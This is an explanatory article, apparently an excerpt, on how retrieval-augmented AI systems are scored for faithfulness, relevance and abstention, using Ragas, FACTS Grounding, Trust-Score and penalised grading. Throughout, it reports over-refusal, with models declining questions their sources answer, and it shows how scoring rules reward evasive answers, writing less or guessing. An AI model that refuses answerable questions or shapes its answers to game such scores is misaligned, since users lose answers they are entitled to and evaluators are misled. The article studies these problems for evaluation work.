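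Language models wrote the flaws in the test items, and Muhamed and colleagues kept only the items that every model in their checking panel approved. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-passage test and 88.3% of a sample from the other test. A perfect score may therefore be impossible, but faulty items can't explain results below 50%.

### Writing around the gap

Real searches return a messier mix of relevant, outdated and irrelevant passages. In *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested models on such mixtures. They collected more than 35,000 passages for 2,366 questions from the web and private collections such as company emails. Professional annotators judged each passage and wrote a reference answer to each question, typically about 190 words long.

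For 427 of the questions, the annotators decided that the passages could not support a good answer and wrote a brief statement saying so. Sorodoc and colleagues call this a deflection, though it is an explicit abstention rather than an evasive answer. GPT-4o did best of the 11 models they tested, but it abstained on only 31.1% of these questions. Amazon's small Nova Micro abstained on 7%. No model wrongly abstained on more than 3.3% of the remaining questions.

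GPT-4o looks far too cautious in RefusalBench and far too willing to answer in GaRAGe. The "answerable" questions in RefusalBench contain a deliberate minor flaw, and the prompt gives the model a set of refusal codes to choose from. GaRAGe asks for a long answer and supplies about 15 passages per question, most of them at least related to the topic, so the model nearly always has something to write about. Calling a model "overcautious" or "overconfident" based on one such test therefore reflects the test's design as much as the model's behavior.

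Sorodoc and colleagues conclude that models tend to summarise whatever they receive instead of selecting what answers the question. In 68.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, the supplied passages supported every sentence that needed support. The figure fell to 51.8% when only passages that the annotators considered relevant were counted. About one answer in six was faithful to the supplied text but relied on passages that the annotators considered irrelevant. For example, if a search returned both last year's and this year's baggage pages, an answer that gave last year's limit would fall into this group.

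The problem grows as the share of relevant passages falls. Sorodoc and colleagues measured the share of answers that both addressed the request and were fully supported by relevant passages. For Amazon's Nova Pro, the best model on this measure, it was 75.3% when more than two thirds of the passages were relevant and 43.9% when fewer than one third were.

### Do larger and newer models handle gaps better?

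Within each model family in GaRAGe, the larger model correctly abstained more often on questions without adequate passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 25.3% of these questions, compared with 15.2% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Amazon's Nova models, Alibaba's Qwen models and the two Mistral models showed the same pattern, though all of them still answered most of these questions.

With one search, Thakur and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between a model's total size and its rate of correct abstention across 20 open-weight models (−0.24). Larger models did tend to answer the answerable questions more accurately (a correlation of 0.60). Across all 27 models, release date had no significant link with correct abstention either.

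With so few models, the study could easily miss a modest effect. It does show that being better at answering questions does not reliably make a model better at recognising gaps. Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters, abstained correctly on 13.0% of the unanswerable questions, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B did so on 56.7%.

The results for release date also depend on whether premise denials count as declining. If they do, newer models perform significantly better, with a correlation of 0.47. Newer models are therefore less likely to invent an answer about an unfamiliar item, but some have become more likely to respond that it doesn't exist. By this looser count, the Qwen3.5 family and Cohere's Command A declined about equally often, at 73.9% and 72.0%. But Command A responded that it lacked the answer in 69.7% of cases, compared with only 35.1% for Qwen3.5.

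Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help models abstain correctly. Without retrieval, turning it on lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points in the 13 models where it can be turned on or off, and over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials. With retrieval, the average barely changed. Muhamed and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

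The most recent systems in these studies are mostly small or mid-sized. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini correctly abstained on 70.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 71.3%, well above the average of 56.4%. Both attempted at least 95% of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested no Anthropic models and none of the largest from OpenAI or Google, so their findings may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

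### Omissions when the evidence is there

Models also leave out material that their sources do contain. In the simplest case, they decline to answer a question that the sources answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, declined 21.3% of the answerable Minecraft questions. The search had returned the passage behind the question in 91% of cases, so for at least 12% of the questions, the model had the passage and still declined. Most configurations declined fewer than 5%.

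Turning reasoning on made the model more willing to answer everything. Its refusals of answerable questions fell to 4%, but its correct abstentions also fell, from 87.7% to 73.7%. The trade-off is sometimes smaller: Gemma 4 31B without reasoning attempted 95.7% of the answerable questions and still abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable ones.

An omission inside an otherwise good answer is harder to detect, because the reply is fluent and gives the user no sign that anything is missing. The citations in GaRAGe give a rough indication of how much models leave out. Sorodoc and colleagues compared the passages each model cited with those the human writer had cited for the same question, all of which were in the model's prompt. GPT-4o cited 59% of the writer's passages, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model cited 44%.

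An answer can lack a citation without lacking the fact, because two passages may contain the same information or the model may use a passage without citing it. Nova Micro had the highest share, 76%, but it also cited many passages that the human writer had not used. A more direct measure is whether the answer adequately addressed the request, with the human answer as a baseline. By this measure, about 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 21% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's had a major problem. GPT-4o also judged the answers, which may have helped its own score.

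Some failures occur when a model has to combine facts. Joren and colleagues found wrong answers where the source contained every necessary fact, but the model failed to connect them or do the arithmetic. For example, a baggage page that gave the voltage, the formula and the limit in three different paragraphs would be sufficient for the passenger's question, but a model could still fail to calculate 74 Wh.

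## How are faithfulness and relevance scored, and what do the scores reward?

Ragas, a testing tool that Es and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores faithfulness and answer relevance, usually between 0 and 1. It calculates the scores with simple arithmetic on the output of an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, and doesn't need an answer key. Several later tools and studies reuse this method or compare their own with it.

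### Counting supported claims

Ragas computes faithfulness in two steps. The judge splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own. It also sees the question, so it can expand a bare "no" into a full statement. The judge then compares each claim with the source and marks it 1 if it follows directly from the source and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of claims marked 1:

Faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

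The judge's instructions, which Es and colleagues keep in the tool's code, include a worked example with a source about John, a computer science student. The claim that John is majoring in biology gets a 0 because the source contradicts it. The claim that he has a part-time job also gets a 0, because the source doesn't mention a job. Claims the source doesn't mention therefore lower the score as much as claims it contradicts.

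The table shows the formula's scores for the five replies about the power bank, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and ignores remarks about what the page lacks.

| Reply | Claims | Supported by the page | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the two rules but no verdict | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B: "Please check with the airline" | 0 | 0 | Undefined (0 ÷ 0) |
| C: probably yes, with the voltage labelled as general knowledge | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
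| D: yes, because it holds 74 Wh, with no label | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| E: yes, citing an invented 20,000 mAh limit | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Reply C makes four claims: the power bank is probably allowed, the limit is 100 Wh, power banks usually have 3.7 V cells, and this one therefore holds about 74 Wh. The page supports only the limit. C is true and answers the passenger's question, but its score is a quarter of A's, even though A does not answer the question.

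C also scores lower than D, which reaches the same conclusion without mentioning the voltage. C shows its reasoning, which adds one more claim that the page can't support. Labeling that claim as outside knowledge doesn't help, because the formula has no separate category for such claims. A developer who chose between prompts on this score alone would rank A first, then D, then C.

Acknowledging a gap in the source can also lower the faithfulness score. Reply A tells the passenger that the page has no conversion from mAh to watt-hours. If the judge counts this as a third claim and finds no direct support for it on the page, A's score drops from 1.0 to 2/3, or 0.67. Omitting the sentence would keep the score at 1.0, but the passenger would lose the most useful part of the reply.

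The scores also depend on how the judge splits the answer into claims. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, modified Ragas to save the judge's intermediate output. They found that the judge sometimes split a simple statement into several claims and left a complex one whole. In reply D, a judge could count "74 Wh is under 100 Wh" as a fourth claim. Because that claim is true by arithmetic, D's score would rise to 2/4, or 0.5, without any change to the reply.

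Padding has a similar effect. If C also repeated the page's rule about 100 to 160 Wh, which is irrelevant to this passenger, it would score 2/5, or 0.4.

A real judge may be more lenient than the table assumes. If it overlooks outside knowledge, as the models that Ding and colleagues tested mostly did, it might accept all four of C's claims and give C a score of 1.0.

### Claims made and claims needed

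A score that divides by the number of claims an answer makes does not penalize omissions. The usual remedy is to add a second score that divides by the number of claims a good answer needs. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its precision score is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, much like Ragas faithfulness. Its coverage score is the share of claims in a reference, such as a human-written answer, that also appear in the model's answer.

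Suppose the reference for the power-bank question contains the same four claims as reply C. Reply A contains only one of them, the 100 Wh limit, so its coverage is 0.25. C's coverage is 1.0. Martin and colleagues combine precision and coverage with the F1 score, a type of average that is low when either number is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

A has a precision of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.25, while C has the reverse, so both get an F1 of 0.4. The combined score no longer favours A, the partial reply, over C, the full one.

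Martin and colleagues also describe a version that checks precision against the reference instead of the source documents. All of C's claims are in the reference, so its F1 rises to 1.0. A's falls to 0.33 because the reference doesn't mention the rule about airline approval. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that this version penalises true claims that the reference omits. The version also requires someone to write a reference for every question, which Ragas was designed to avoid.

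### Working back from the answer to the question

Ragas measures relevance less directly. According to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the tool's current documentation, a language model reads only the answer and writes three questions that it could be answering. An embedding model then converts these questions and the real one into vectors. Ragas compares each written question with the real one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is the average:

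Answer relevance = (similarity 1 + similarity 2 + similarity 3) ÷ 3

The reasoning is that a reader should be able to reconstruct the question from a good answer. In the documentation's example, a user asks where France is and what its capital is. The answer "France is in western Europe" leads only to questions about location, which match the original question less closely than questions about both location and capital would.

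The score doesn't measure how much of the question the answer covers. In the documentation's example, a complete answer to "When was the first super bowl?" scores 0.92. An answer to half of a two-part question could score well above 0.5, because the questions written from it would still be about the same subject.

A false answer can score about as well on relevance as a true one. "Yes, you can take a 20,000 mAh power bank on board" and "No, you can't take a 20,000 mAh power bank on board" get almost the same score because the questions generated from them are almost the same.

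The telecom study shows how little relevance scores can fall when answers are wrong. Roychowdhury and colleagues gave the open model Mistral 7B one retrieved passage for each of 715 questions about telecom standards. The table compares cases where the search found the right passage with cases where it didn't. Factual correctness here measures how well the claims in an answer match those in an expert's answer.

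| Average score | Right passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Faithfulness | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Factual correctness | 0.77 | 0.24 |

With the wrong passage, the answers were mostly incorrect, but their relevance dropped by only 0.04.

### The zero for noncommittal answers

An explicit abstention would also score well under this formula. "I don't know whether a 20,000 mAh power bank is allowed on board" contains the whole question, so a model could reconstruct it almost perfectly. Ragas has a separate rule to prevent this, which is in the tool's code but not in the 2023 paper's formula or the current documentation.

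Each time the model writes a question, it also marks whether the answer is noncommittal, which the prompt defines as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous". The prompt gives "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as examples. If the model marks the answer noncommittal all three times, the code multiplies the average similarity by zero. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the metric, describes the same rule.

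Reply B, "Please check with the airline before you travel", would probably get a zero, as it should. "The page doesn't give enough information to answer" would probably get a zero too, even if it were correct and the assistant had instructions to use only the page. The relevance calculation doesn't use the source, so it can't distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* recommends a simpler method, in which a judge reads the question and answer and decides whether the answer is relevant. Its prompt also fails partial answers and refusals, even when refusing is appropriate.

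The rule also makes scores for hedged answers unstable. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of marking reply A as noncommittal on each attempt, because A says that the page doesn't settle the question. If the three decisions were independent, A would score zero in about 34% of runs (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and keep its full average in the rest. In practice the decisions will tend to match, because the same model evaluates the same text, but a borderline answer can still switch between zero and a fairly good score.

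### What abstention does to averages

A system's overall faithfulness score can change considerably depending on how it counts abstentions. Fasolino withdrew an earlier finding because the measure used had counted abstentions as supported answers.

The study altered retrieved passages, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Madrid, and measured how a small Llama model responded as more passages were altered. The earlier analysis classed an answer as unsupported if fewer than 30% of its words appeared in the passages the model received.

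By that measure, the share of unsupported answers fell from 28.9% to 12.2% as more passages were altered, which made the model look more faithful under attack. But among answers that committed to a claim, the share fell only from 33.1% to 25.4%, and not steadily.

The two sets of figures imply that abstentions rose from about 13% to 52% of answers. When 28.9% of all answers and 33.1% of committed answers were unsupported, about 87% of answers were committed (28.9 ÷ 33.1). When those shares were 12.2% and 25.4%, only 48% were committed (12.2 ÷ 25.4). If abstentions had stayed at 13%, the overall share of unsupported answers would have fallen only to about 22%.

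Another weakness of the measure was that it compared answers with the altered passages, so an answer that copied "Madrid" counted as supported. In the corrected study, 57.6% of the answers that repeated an altered detail also declined to commit, typically by quoting the false value and then saying that the context was insufficient. A yes-or-no label for abstention can't describe such replies. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, adds a "hedge" category for replies that decline and then answer anyway.

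An invented comparison shows how the denominator can decide which system looks better. Each assistant receives the same 100 questions.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 90 | 50 |
| Answers the source fully supports | 72 | 45 |
| Supported answers as a share of answers given | 80% | 90% |
| Supported answers as a share of all questions | 72% | 45% |
| Supported answers plus abstentions, as a share of all questions | 82% | 95% |

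The share of given answers that are supported helps a user decide whether to trust an answer they have received. The share of all questions that get a supported answer shows how often users get what they came for. Counting abstentions along with supported answers gives the share of users who avoid an unsupported answer, which matters most where such answers do serious harm. Fasolino's 12.2% was a valid measure of how often users would see an unsupported answer, but not evidence that the model's answers had become better supported.

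Comparing only the answers given is also flawed, because a cautious assistant tends to skip the hard questions. Y's 90% may come from easier questions than X's 80%. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both assistants answered.

None of these figures show whether Y's 50 abstentions were justified. Ordinary accuracy doesn't either, because it gives zero to both an invented answer and an honest "I don't know", as *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) points out. To judge the abstentions, an evaluator has to know which questions the source can answer.

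*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, uses such labels to adjust Ragas faithfulness. According to the paper, the metric wasn't built to score "I don't know" replies, because their words may not match the source. A separate judge first detects these replies with over 97% accuracy. If the question is unanswerable, an "I don't know" gets 1 and any other reply gets 0. If the question is fully or partly answerable, an "I don't know" gets 0 and other replies keep their usual score.

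This corrects how complete refusals are scored, but it makes the scores of partial answers depend heavily on how someone labelled the question. If the power-bank question is labelled "unanswerable", reply A gets 0 because it gives some information, while a bare "I don't know" gets 1. If the question is labelled "partly answerable", reply A keeps its faithfulness score and "I don't know" gets 0.

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) gives credit for several types of response. When a request is underspecified, for example, a system can refuse, ask for clarification or give a balanced reply that covers several readings. The "acceptable ratio" is the share of such responses. A system that refused everything could score well on it, so the benchmark also includes answerable questions and reports the share of requests left unanswered.

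### Do the scores agree with human judgement?

Es and colleagues tested Ragas on 50 questions about Wikipedia pages. For each question, two people chose the more faithful of two answers and the more relevant of two others. Ragas scored the chosen answer higher 95% of the time for faithfulness and 78% for relevance, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers simply told ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10, its ratings matched people's choices 72% of the time for faithfulness and 52% for relevance.

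The faithfulness test was fairly easy. ChatGPT wrote both answers in each pair, about events too recent for its training data, but it was given the page for only one of them. The test also shows only that Ragas usually gives the better of two answers a higher score. It doesn't show that an answer scoring 0.25 is bad, or that the difference between 0.25 and 0.33 is meaningful. With 50 comparisons, the 78% for relevance has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

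Roychowdhury and colleagues reached a similar view of the two metrics in a more technical field. Their experts found that faithfulness scores generally matched their own assessments, but relevance scores were unreliable. Some of the questions the model generated from the answers were incorrect or trivial paraphrases.

They mostly blame cosine similarity. Some embedding models give high similarity even to unrelated sentences, so a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. When Roychowdhury and colleagues adapted one embedding model to telecom text, its searches found the right passage for 526 questions instead of 502, but the average relevance score on those questions fell from 0.78 to 0.55. A different, unadapted embedding model gave an average of 0.90. Relevance scores from two systems are therefore comparable only if the evaluator uses the same embedding model for both.

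Using an LLM to judge relevance directly, instead of comparing embeddings, avoids this problem but creates others. The data company Snowflake tested an LLM judge for answer relevance on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. Of the answers the judge labelled relevant, 99% were relevant, but it labelled only 66% of all the relevant answers correctly. Evaluations that use this judge would therefore overstate how often a system fails to answer.

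A faithfulness score can also match experts' judgments of faithfulness without being a good measure of truth. Experts judged 74% of Mistral 7B's answers with a faithfulness score above 0.7 to be correct. When the search returned the wrong passage, a version of the model with further training on telecom material scored higher than the original on factual correctness (0.36 versus 0.24) but lower on faithfulness (0.58 versus 0.71).

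Roychowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the model's use of its own knowledge. They consider the lower faithfulness score correct because, ideally, the system should not have answered from a wrong passage. The same argument would justify C's 0.25 if the airline wants every claim to come from its page. If the airline instead wants passengers to get correct answers, with any outside knowledge clearly marked, the score does not measure that.

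### Different measures called "faithfulness"

Ragas compares an answer with everything the search returned. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, used a much narrower test. They gave models up to 15 passages of official UK public health guidance for each of 760 questions, but they gave the LLM judging faithfulness only the passage that the question was based on. An answer failed if it contained any claim or advice that wasn't in that passage.

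Only 64% of the best model's answers passed. Most medium and large models did far better on completeness, with about 88–97% of their answers including all the key points. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the models tended to give more guidance than the question required.

Such an answer might use only official guidance, accurately reported from another passage in the prompt. Ragas would count that guidance as supported. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't distinguish it from an invention, so the 36% failure rate doesn't show how often the best model made things up. The extra guidance could still matter to a health agency, since it gives readers more to misunderstand.

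The multi-passage part of RefusalBench avoids this ambiguity by reporting support from all the passages and support from the relevant ones as separate scores. In GaRAGe, the dataset that part is based on, the choice between the two changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by almost 17 points. Other tools are looser than Ragas because they deduct only for claims that the source contradicts. They would give replies C and D a score of 1.0, but they would give the same score to an answer made up entirely of claims that the source never mentions.

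Even with a fixed definition, people don't always agree on which answers are faithful. Two experts independently assessed 100 of the answers in the public health study. Feldman and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Criterion | Between the experts | Between the judge and each expert |
|---|---|---|
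| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 and 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 and 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 and 0.17 |

The judge agreed with the experts about faithfulness as well as they agreed with each other. It did little better than chance on factual consistency, which measures whether an answer reports the guidance accurately. An automated score can therefore be fairly reliable on whether an answer goes beyond its passage but unreliable on whether the answer reports that passage accurately.

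Studies also differ in whether they score claims or whole answers. Feldman and colleagues fail an entire answer for one addition, while Ragas deducts only that claim's share. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the source supports each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. Its average Ragas score would be 0.95, but it would pass an all-or-nothing test only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Longer answers fail such a test more often even when their claims are equally well supported, so a model can raise its pass rate by writing less.

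## How can an evaluator tell invention, evasion and justified refusal apart?

Short, empty answers can score well on faithfulness, so an evaluator also has to check whether a response does what the user asked. To judge a refusal, the evaluator has to compare it with the source. "The page does not say" is a justified refusal if the page lacks the answer and an over-refusal if the page contains it.

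### Two checks in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, checks an answer's relevance first and its faithfulness second. It has 1,719 human-written prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each prompt supplies a document, restricts the model to it, and makes a request that calls for a long response, such as a summary or a comparison. The documents average about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the longest have 32,000.

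In the first check, LLM judges decide whether the response adequately addresses the request. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, based on a research report full of statistics and case studies. The response calls wind energy renewable and clean, then says "it has some challenges too". The report supports all of this, but the response leaves out costs, suitable locations and harm to wildlife.

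Each judge lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance and compares the response with a baseline response. It then reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. A response with major issues is "ineligible", and the benchmark counts it as inaccurate even if the document supports every claim in it.

In the second check, the judges decide whether the prompt supports every claim in the response. A response with even one unsupported claim fails. The instructions for two of the three judges exempt sentences that need no support, such as greetings and disclaimers. Reply A's remark that the baggage page has no conversion should therefore not count against the reply, whereas Ragas might treat it as an unsupported claim.

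The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the final score is the average of their results. Jacovi and colleagues used models from three companies because models tend to rate their own responses higher, in this case by about 3% on average.

Reply B tells the passenger to ask the airline and makes no claims, so only the first check can catch it. C, D and E would all fail the second check. The design can therefore separate evasion from invention, but it treats C's openly labelled voltage the same way as E's made-up rule.

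### How much evasion does the first check catch?

Jacovi and colleagues report that disqualifying ineligible responses lowered scores by 1–5%. Averaged over all three judges and both sets of prompts, the drop ranged from 0.4 points for OpenAI's o1-preview to 2.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which fell from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. But the two Gemini models were only 0.2 points apart before the disqualifications and 0.7 points apart after them, well within the margin of error.

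Such small drops could mean that models rarely give empty responses, or that the judges rarely detect them. A test on 450 human-labelled responses suggests that the judges miss many empty ones.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Ineligible responses missed | Eligible responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.9 | 62.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.3 | 74.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.2 | 80.7% | 5.3% |

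Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting ineligible responses and one for spotting eligible ones. The error rates imply that about a third of the 450 responses were ineligible, so tossing a coin would have scored about 49. The judges classified 67–70% of the responses correctly, but a judge that approved everything would have been right 67% of the time. (The published table doesn't state which class the error rates refer to. The reading here is the only one that fits how few responses the benchmark disqualified.)

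The rule for combining the judges makes the check weaker still, because it disqualifies a response only if all three find major issues. The three together can't catch more than GPT-4o catches alone, which is 19% of ineligible responses. If their errors were independent, they would catch far fewer:

0.373 × 0.260 × 0.193 ≈ 0.019

That is about 2%. The true figure is probably in between, since the judges are likely to agree on the most blatant cases. In return, the rule wrongly disqualifies at most 5% of eligible responses. Jacovi and colleagues chose the rule to keep the benchmark focused on grounding while removing the worst responses. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are complete.

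The judges in the first check also don't see the document. When Jacovi and colleagues included it, each judge missed even more of the ineligible responses (74–92%). Without the document, a judge can't tell whether a vague response left out something important, or whether "The document does not say" is true.

The second check also has errors. In a separate test on 402 responses, the judges accepted 32% to 56% of those that people had marked as inaccurate.

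### Version 2 and its limits

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced version 2, which keeps the prompts and the two checks but uses two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revised instructions for the grounding check. On 320 new responses with human labels, each new judge had a macro-F1 of about 65 for grounding, compared with 53–60 for the old ones. Cheng and colleagues give no such figure for the first check, so it is unclear whether the new judges are better at catching evasion.

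Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding results in December 2025 with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. By late March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter about AI benchmarks. Developers have released stronger models since then.

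Two of the top three models in December were also judges, which is a reason to give small differences little weight. Google also has a stake in the results. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) explains that Kaggle runs the tests and holds the private prompts, but Google owns Kaggle.

The benchmark's main limit for evaluating refusals is its prompts. Prompt writers had to produce requests that the document could answer and that did not require mathematics or complex reasoning, which would have excluded the power-bank question. A model that declines is therefore almost always wrong, and a model that never detects missing information is not penalized.

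### Comparing refusals with what the source can answer

Testing refusals requires both answerable and unanswerable questions, labelled as such. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) base their Trust-Score metric on such labels. They divide each reference answer into claims and label the question answerable if the retrieved passages support at least one claim. Otherwise, the model should refuse.

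The metric then calculates one F1 score for refusing and another for answering, and averages them:

F1 for refusing = 2 × justified refusals ÷ (all refusals + all unanswerable questions)

F1 for answering = 2 × answerable questions answered ÷ (all questions answered + all answerable questions)

Suppose an airline tests its assistant on 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions. The assistant refuses 30 questions, 24 of them unanswerable. It answers the other 70, of which 54 are answerable. Its F1 is 48 ÷ 70 = 0.69 for refusing and 108 ÷ 130 = 0.83 for answering, which gives an average of 0.76. The average falls if the assistant answers questions it should refuse or refuses questions it should answer.

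A model that ignores the passages can still get a fair number of points. Of the 948 questions Song and colleagues used from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, 610 were answerable. On a scale of 0 to 100, always answering scores 39.2 and always refusing scores 26.3. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, only 207 of 1,000 were answerable, so always answering scores 17.2 and always refusing scores 44.2. A score of 40 is therefore better than either fixed policy on ASQA but worse than refusing everything on ELI5. Meta's Llama 3 8B, prompted with two worked examples, answered only 1.5% of the ASQA questions and scored 28.6.

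This part of the metric doesn't depend on the content of the answers. The full Trust-Score averages it with a correctness score and a citation score. The correctness score counts only the reference claims that the passages support, so a model can't raise it by adding facts from memory.

Trust-Score doesn't penalise a partial answer for leaving out what the source lacks. If the reference answer to the power-bank question had the same four claims as reply C, the page would support only one of them, the 100 Wh limit. Replies A and C both state that limit, so both would get full marks for correctness. The coverage score described by Martin and colleagues counts all four claims, so A would get only 0.25.

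Trust-Score's weakness is its definition of "answerable". It counts the power-bank question as answerable because the page supports one of the four claims, even though the page can't settle the question. If an assistant correctly replied "The page does not contain enough information to answer", Trust-Score would record an excessive refusal. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context avoids this by requiring enough information for a definite answer, but it doesn't distinguish a source that answers half of a question from one that answers none of it.

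### Separate verdicts for missing and wrong facts

Answerability labels don't show what is wrong with the answers a model does give. FACTS Multimodal, another part of Google's suite, has about 1,500 questions about images and scores each response with two verdicts, coverage and no-contradiction. For each question, people list the essential facts and other relevant ones. A response must meet a threshold of half the essential facts to pass on coverage. It passes on no-contradiction if none of its claims conflict with the listed facts, the image or common knowledge. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both.

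In one example, a user asks what a locomotive is and when it was introduced. The model identifies the locomotive correctly but gives the wrong year, so the response covers one of the two essential facts and contradicts the other.

Cheng and colleagues publish the share of responses that pass each verdict and the share that pass both. The other figures in this table are calculated from those shares by subtraction.

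| Response | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the essential facts, no contradiction | 46.1% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| Covers them but contains a contradiction | 22.3% | 15.8% | 32.1% |
| Leaves too many out, no contradiction | 11.2% | 20.6% | 6.3% |
| Leaves too many out and contains a contradiction | 20.4% | 19.5% | 35.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are only two points apart in overall accuracy, but they fail in different ways. GPT-5 more often gives an incomplete answer with no errors, a category that would include evasive and partial answers. Gemini 3 Pro more often includes the essential facts along with an error. A developer would need different remedies for the two models, but couldn't tell this from a single accuracy score.

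The judge for these verdicts also agreed with people better than the FACTS Grounding judges did on eligibility, with a macro-F1 of 72.3 for coverage and 78.2 for contradictions. A list of essential facts probably makes omissions easier to spot than a general question about whether a response is adequate. However, the test sets differed, and someone has to write a list for every question.

The no-contradiction verdict, like other measures that deduct only for contradictions, is too lenient for an assistant restricted to its sources. The leniency suits questions about images, which often require knowledge that the image doesn't contain. For a restricted assistant, the second verdict would have to assess whether the sources support the answer.

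### When does guessing pay?

Evaluators also have to decide how many points each outcome is worth, and this determines whether a model does better by guessing or by abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p − k(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score is above zero, which happens when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). The last column of the table shows the expected score for a model that is 60% sure.

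| Penalty k | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score from answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

When a test has no penalty for wrong answers and gives no credit for "I don't know", even a wild guess can only help a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep inventing answers after training meant to stop them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is in effect training it to guess. They show that guessing is the best strategy under this grading, but not how much of the invention in real models comes from it.

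They also apply the point to retrieval. If a search finds no clear answer and the benchmark gives no credit for abstaining, a model still scores better by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the penalty to existing benchmarks and stating it in each question. For a required confidence t, the penalty is t ÷ (1 − t), which is the same rule rearranged. (They give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.) The best balance between answering and abstaining depends on the penalty, so a model that isn't given the penalty can't adjust to it, and a ranking would partly reflect which model's usual balance happened to suit it.

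Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. In FACTS Parametric, which tests models on factual questions without any source, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and declined 1.9%, so about 41% of its answers were wrong. GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%, which leaves about 31% wrong. With no penalty, o3 leads by 1.3 points. GPT-5 takes the lead at any penalty above roughly 0.13, and with k = 1 it leads by about 9 points (24.7 to 15.9).

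### A penalty for answering beyond the source

This rule rewards true answers wherever they come from, so it doesn't test whether a model followed a source restriction. Reply D would earn a full point under any value of k because its "yes" is correct. To test the restriction, an evaluator also needs questions that the source can't answer.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate*, by Alden Do Rosario and two colleagues, combines penalised scoring with such questions. All three work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three products they tested. They disclose this and have released their data, and their product did not come first.

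The evaluation used 1,000 short factual questions, each paired with one web document. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer, and these stayed in the set as "canaries" (questions that test whether a system goes beyond its source). All three products received the same documents and were asked every question three times. A wrong answer lost 4 points, so answering raised a product's expected score only when its confidence was above 80%. Any answer to a canary also lost 4 points, even if it was true.

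| Product | Correct | Abstained | Correct when it answered | Canaries answered | Score (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

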